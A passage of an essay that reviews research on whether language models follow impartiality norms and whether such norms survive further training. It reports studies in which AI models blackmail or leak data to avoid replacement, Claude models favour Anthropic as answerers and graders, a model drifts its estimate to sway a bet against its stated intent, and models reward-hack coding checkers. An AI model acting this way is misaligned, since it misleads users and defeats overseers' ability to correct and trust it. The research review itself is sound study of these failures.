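All three Claude models favoured Anthropic, the GPT models were neutral and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Some models may have interpreted the question as partly about the named company, which would make the name relevant. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which the company's name appeared only as a tag at the end of a sceptical tweet, and the user asked whether any company would build human-level AI from language models. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic, the GPT models were again neutral and Gemini again leaned against Google.

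The bias can be hard for a user to notice. In a third test, someone with an interesting job is offered a better-paid but duller one at another company, and asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make their jobs more interesting, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. It often mentioned a possible conflict of interest in those answers, but most of the other models never did. Again, all the Claude models favoured Anthropic, the GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini had a slight bias the other way.

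GPT-5.4 was less neutral as a grader. Betley and colleagues had coding agents pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the file randomly attributed them to different models. A fair grader would therefore choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent, running Opus 4.7, chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent, running GPT-5.4, preferred the GPT-4o label to the Claude Opus 3 label on general questions but not on proofs.

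The researchers warn against using these results to rank companies. They developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first, which probably made Claude look worse. GPT-5.5's neutral result could also mean either that it follows a norm of impartiality or that it has no preference for OpenAI for such a norm to restrain.

The differences between companies suggest that something in their training affects the bias. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success, but also says Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when it helps people. The researchers think the description of Claude's commercial role could have influenced its answers despite the instruction, though they haven't tested this. Capability doesn't explain the pattern well, since the bias rose between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and then fell in 4.8.

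In another of their tests, models acted on moral concerns that nobody asked them to consider. A user wants an accurate estimate of, say, the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate is on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, compared with the 50% we would expect from a model that ignored the bet. GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time.

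In one case, the good cause would receive a donation only if Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. In its summarised reasoning, the model resolved to ignore the bet and repeatedly said it should be accurate, but its estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million to 41 million, and it finally answered 36 million. This is some evidence that concern for good outcomes can influence a model's choices, even against instructions. But the bias was just as strong, or nearly so, when the only consequence was that the user and a friend might have to run 200 metres naked, so it isn't specifically a concern for everyone's good.

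### Stating, applying and being governed

Some of these experiments test whether a model states a norm, others whether it applies the norm when asked, and others whether it follows the norm unprompted. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nunes and others that found gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgements.

Preferences can also fail to guide behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and found that each model ranked them coherently. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the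 work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Adding a plea for effort to the prompt produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. A model whose choices imply unequal exchange rates between lives therefore doesn't necessarily work harder for the lives it ranks higher. By the same reasoning, a model that ranks all lives equally might not act on that ranking.

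| Study | What the model had to do | What this mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Marraffini and colleagues | rate general moral statements | stating impartiality |
| Takemoto | choose who survives a crash | applying human preferences, partial ones included |
| Lehr and colleagues | rate candidates and products under an assigned identity | applying one standard to oneself and rivals |
| Betley and colleagues | answer questions in which the company's name is irrelevant | being governed by impartiality without a reminder |
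| Zhou and Ackerman | write for a prize that funds a liked or disliked outcome | being governed by a stated preference |

The models did best on impartiality when they only had to state it. But the studies used different models and different norms, so the table doesn't show one model getting steadily worse. The models also lost nothing by being impartial in any of these tests, whereas they lost points by cooperating in a social dilemma.

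### Whether a reliable norm is more than a text pattern

Someone could reply that it doesn't matter where a norm came from if a model applies it reliably to new cases. A judge learns from teachers and books that a defendant's name is irrelevant. If she ignores names in every case, including kinds of case her books never covered, nobody would say she merely repeats a pattern from her reading. It seems unfair to say this of a model that does the same.

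The reply is right about the word "merely", since learning a norm from text doesn't by itself make it weak. This also applies to any coherence that models have learned from text.

But the reply helps only if models apply the norm reliably, and new wording alone is a weak test of that. Models answered the 90 new statements much as they answered the originals, but GPT-4 wrote the new statements using the originals as examples. A stronger test includes a familiar cue that could bias the model away from the impartial answer, such as its own name or its maker's. A model that had learned only to sound fair would probably fail that test, and several models did.

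Even so, some of those failures were easy to correct. When the researchers told the grading agents to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment, the Claude agent stopped favouring any label, while the OpenAI agent continued. Both were unbiased when told to load only the questions and answers. The Claude agent could evidently work out that fairness meant ignoring the labels, but it didn't do so until the instructions mentioned fairness.

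## Whether norms learned from text survive further training

Premise 4 is that a norm a model learned only from text guides its actions less reliably, and is easier to lose, than a norm selected by training for capability. But language models learn consistency from text too. Before a model attempts any scored problem, it has trained on vast numbers of proofs, contracts and detective stories in which a contradiction counts as a mistake. If consistency norms and impartiality norms both come from human writing, their origin can't explain why one should be firmer than the other.

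A defender of the premise can reply that the difference arises later, when developers train the model on tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as the areas in which a program can check answers automatically. In all of these, a model tends to lose points for contradicting itself but not for favouring its owner. On this reply, task training keeps reinforcing consistency but ignores impartiality, which therefore depends on what the model learned before.

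A norm that training ignores won't necessarily fade. The standard objective for this kind of training, as the guide gives it, amounts to maximising

average score − β × (distance from the earlier model),

where β sets how heavily the developer penalises changes in behaviour. Suppose a model could solve a problem equally well with a courteous answer or a rude one, and has so far been courteous. Both answers get full marks, but rudeness incurs the penalty, so training favours the old manner. The penalty protects an unrewarded norm only in situations that the training covers, and only while breaking the norm gains less than the penalty costs.

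### Putting a reward on a norm

The defender's reply also assumes that later training has to ignore impartiality. But developers choose the rewards, and they can reward any norm they can grade.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and left the other with 0. The prompt never named the game, labelled the moves "action1" and "action2", and asked the model to aim for the highest possible score. The researchers compared four rewards:

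- the model's own points
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round
- the two players' points added together
- the model's own points minus the same penalty.

The third reward satisfies anonymity, because swapping the players' points leaves the total unchanged.

After 1,000 rounds of training against tit-for-tat, the model rewarded for its own points had learned to defect. This is a poor long-run strategy, since steady defection earns 1 point a round against tit-for-tat and steady cooperation earns 3. The reward for each move probably included only that round's points, not the effect of the retaliation that followed. The model trained on the penalty almost never defected against a cooperator. It also learned to cooperate in general, which its reward did not require. The model trained on the total settled into mutual cooperation, even though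 it was still prompted to get the highest score.

Tennant and colleagues also trained models for 500 rounds with their own points as the reward, and then for another 500 with a moral reward. These models only partly gave up their selfish strategy during training, but in later tests they played much like the models given moral rewards throughout.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers gave them four other games with new labels for the moves. The models trained on the penalty still hardly ever defected against a cooperator. The models trained on the total did worse, cooperating almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where the players' combined score is highest if they defect. An agent that gave both players' points equal weight would have defected in that game. These models had apparently learned a habit of cooperating, which happened to coincide with impartiality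 in the original game.

The trained habit also has a drawback. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which moral constraints encouraged cooperation but made models easier for selfish agents to exploit. With Tennant's payoffs, a model that always cooperates gets 0 in every round against a constant defector, who gets 4. An impartial agent should accept this, because the total of 4 is higher than the total of 2 they would get if both defected. But if a developer later rewarded the model only for its own points, every such round would push it towards defecting.

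Developers can use the same methods to teach conflicting norms. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded models for reasoning in line with a chosen moral theory, then tested them on dilemmas unlike those in training. Training for utilitarian reasoning raised the score for that theory from about 0.21 to 0.96, and training for deontological reasoning, which judges acts by duties and rules, raised its score from about 0.21 to 0.66. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o further on small sets of game decisions to act either as a purely selfish agent or as a morally motivated one. A reward can therefore maintain impartiality, as task training maintains consistency, but only if a developer chooses to provide that reward.

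Rewarding a model for following one norm can disturb its other norms. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, applied rewards like Tennant's to larger models. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, moral rewards cut accuracy on 200 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong from 78% to 66.5%, while selfish rewards left it at 77.5%. The model still answered clearly, so the drop came from changed verdicts. Two smaller models showed no such loss, and one of them improved slightly. The loss may therefore be peculiar to the largest model, but it is a reason not to assume that training a norm in a game will improve moral judgement elsewhere.

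### Training on written principles

Anthropic has tried to teach its models a broader set of norms. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution and invented stories about AI systems that behave well. They then tested the models in scenarios where an AI could protect itself or its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing the engineer who is about to replace it. Training on both the documents and the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

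They had earlier tried a more obvious method, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do wrong in scenarios much like the tests. This lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice worked as well as a set 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests.

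Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that written principles can change what a model learns from later examples. They trained two copies of a small model on different documents about the same cheese preferences. One set attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy tended to favour cheaper items in fields such as art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

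In a more serious test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. To behave well, it has to accept its own replacement. Training on documents about the principles and then on examples of good conduct reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced it as much. Training only on examples that included step-by-step reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%, though adding many more examples closed the gap in the second model.

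These results count against premise 4's claim about action. Models learned norms from documents and examples, and followed them in unfamiliar situations even when this somewhat hindered an assigned goal. But blackmail and leaking breach honesty, trust and obedience as much as impartiality, so a model could pass all these tests and still give its user's convenience ten times the weight of a stranger's.

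Some evidence also suggests that the effects last. Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, and those that had trained on the constitution kept their advantage. But the tasks were chosen to reward harmless behaviour, so the models were still being rewarded for following norms close to those in the text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave four models identical later training, with over two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models first trained on favourable accounts of AI behaviour remained better behaved than the baseline. This later training also included many safety examples, so neither study shows what happens when developers reward only success at tasks.

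### Losing a norm without being trained against it

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) provides the clearest case of a norm fading under unrelated training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose compassion for animals partly because developers' usual training hardly touches it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand documents presenting concern for animals as part of good decision-making, and another on questions with compassionate answers. Then they trained both further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

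| Unrelated examples since the compassion training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the first model lost 29 points after further training on 2,500 examples, even though none of them rewarded indifference. The second model then caught up, probably by getting better at answering questions, while the first got no worse. The documents' advantage therefore disappeared, but it is less clear how much of the original compassion was lost.

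Models trained on the documents about animal welfare also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. This effect was more durable and remained after the unrelated training. In a related experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that training a model to copy sample answers greatly reduced its compassion for animals, while reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not. They suggest that the order of training may explain why their results look less stable than those of *Alignment Pretraining*. They added their documents to a model that could already follow instructions, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* started from a base model.

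Training on tool use can also erode norms. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of an assistant using tools over several steps, and tested whether it would leak confidential information to achieve an assigned goal. Before this training, the model leaked in 4.6% of trials. Training on records containing misconduct raised the rate to about 24%, and so did training on a version with the harmful actions filtered out. Records that were harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) also reports that harmless training in reasoning made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, though a little safety training reversed this effect.

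Other training barely changes a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that Llama and Qwen models took on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training on sample conversations changed these stances quickly. In one model, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of that training. Later training on which answers people preferred usually changed the models' stances little.

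This seems to be because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express almost the same values. Suppose raters compare two neutral answers about immigration and prefer the clearer one. The model learns to be clear and gets no signal to take a side. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed in values, the same kind of training did shift the model's stances. Scoring on mathematics may leave impartiality unchanged for a similar reason, since correct and incorrect proofs rarely differ in whose interests they favour. But an agent that earns a commission or plays against rivals may score higher when it is less impartial.

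Many reasoning models cooperate less in social dilemmas than the models they were compared with, perhaps partly because further training eroded norms they had learned from text. But most of these comparisons were between separately trained models, so they can't establish that one model lost a norm the other kept.

### Fragile norms or entangled norms

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior much more widely than intended. In a 2025 study, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It did not appear when models were trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

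*Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets this as erosion, in which a modest amount of bad data wears away a thin layer of good conduct that later training had added to the model. This interpretation would support premise 4.

The comparison with teaching material suggests another interpretation. Those examples also contained insecure code, but the user had a good reason to want it. The carelessness or malice implied by giving a user flawed code without warning seems to be what spread to other subjects. If a model represents not harming users, honesty and good manners as parts of one character, then training it to violate one weakens the others. Norms linked in this way are harder to separate than the claim about capability implies. A developer who rewarded careful, honest work might also strengthen fairness.

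Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking raises the same problem in a setting closer to capability training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the checker, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests without doing its job. The study found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks from production training also began to misbehave in other ways. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite its further finding that later fine-tuning corrected this misconduct only in settings that resembled chat. On the fragile reading, the flawed tasks weakened the model's norms, and later fine-tuning made up for only part of the damage. On the entangled reading, rewarding dishonesty weakened other norms too, and a checker that could not be fooled might have preserved them.

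Both interpretations assume that the change in behaviour is real and stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment with narrow training, but found that models could repeatedly misbehave and recover. It found little evidence of a lasting internal change, and suggests that part of the effect may come from superficial features of the training data and the tests.

The evidence that norms are entangled with one another is fairly good. Teaching compassion for animals also increased compassion for people, a penalty for betraying cooperators made a model more cooperative in general, and stories about well-behaved machines reduced blackmail. The evidence that norms are entangled with skill is much weaker. Teaching compassion did not significantly change scores on Brazilek and Tidmarsh's test of general ability, and harmless practice with tools led to more leaking. In the reward-hacking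 study, models got higher scores as their conduct got worse.

Premise 4 can still be true under the first kind of entanglement, where impartiality is tied to honesty and kindness, because all three may weaken together when training rewards none of them. Task training would steadily reinforce impartiality, as it does consistency, only if impartiality were linked to skill.

### How to test the premise directly

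None of these experiments compares coherence norms and impartiality norms in the same model. A direct test would measure how well a model follows each kind before and after training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, scored only on correct answers. The developer would not explicitly reward either kind, though contradictions would still tend to lower the score.

Researchers would need a comparison group, because almost any further training changes a model somewhat. They could train a second copy on the same tasks with scores assigned at random. Suppose they got the following results (the figures are invented).

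| | Choices free of contradictions | Choices giving a stranger equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 70% |
| After training with real scores | 93% | 58% |
| After training with random scores | 80% | 60% |

Here disturbance alone lowers the two norms by 5 and 10 points. Real scores more than make up the loss in consistency but have no effect on impartiality, as premise 4 predicts. If impartiality had stayed at 70% in both copies, that would have shown that it lasts without any reward. If it had risen to 80% only with real scores, that would be good evidence that impartiality is linked to skill.

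To test whether a model gives people equal weight, researchers could have it divide a benefit between its user and a stranger and vary which of them needs it more. Swapping patients' names would not be enough, because a model that always put citizens first could pass. Researchers should also measure repeatedly during training, as Bhatia and colleagues did, since a norm that collapses in the first hundred steps probably has a different problem from one that declines steadily.

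Finally, the test should require the model to give something up to follow the norm. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes increasing what an agent must give up to act morally and measuring how long it keeps doing so. An agent that is kind only because kindness has benefited it should stop when kindness no longer does. Some agents ignore losses of every kind, so the proposal includes the same measurement for a morally neutral act. If a model would give up 5 points to spare a stranger a loss, but would also give up 5 points to have its answers in blue type, its sacrifice for the stranger would not be evidence of concern. If it would give up 5 points for the stranger and nothing for the blue type, both before and after the task training, the norm would have survived in the sense that premise 4 denies.
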